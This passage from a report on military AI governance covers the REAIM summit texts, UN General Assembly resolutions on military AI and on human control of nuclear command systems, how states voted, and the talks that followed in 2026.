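The A Coruña text is weaker than the Blueprint in one respect, because it has no clause on nuclear weapons. Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), find this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals. A UN vote two months earlier supports their explanation. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of the systems through which states command nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions,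 Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Britain and France voted against, although all three had endorsed clause 5 of the Blueprint 15 months before. They may accept that a machine should not decide to launch and still reject a UN demand about how they run their own systems.

### The General Assembly

Soon after the Seoul summit, South Korea and the Netherlands, with Kenya in their core group, took the broader subject of military AI to the UN General Assembly. Their resolution was the first at the UN specifically on military AI. Member states affirmed that international law applies to the technology and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted* (2024). The First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament,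 approved the resolution in November 2024. The vote was 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it.

The United States voted for the resolution in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025. American diplomats said the second risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly still adopted it by 167 votes to 5. China voted in favour, though it had refused to endorse the Blueprint the year before. That fits Hong's suggestion that Beijing objects more to the forum than to the subject, although the UN text also asked less of states than the Blueprint did.

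The 2025 resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Most of the states present wanted a permanent UN process open to every member, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The United States stayed away. Russia attended, called the REAIM summits "destructive", and insisted that any new talks work by consensus.

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted the Korean-Dutch resolution for a third year, with 171 states in favour. This version provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). Ten days earlier Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, had warned that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow" (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026).

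In November 2026, the separate talks on autonomous weapons produced an agreement, weakened by Russian opposition, to develop regulations by 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Kenya will host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027.
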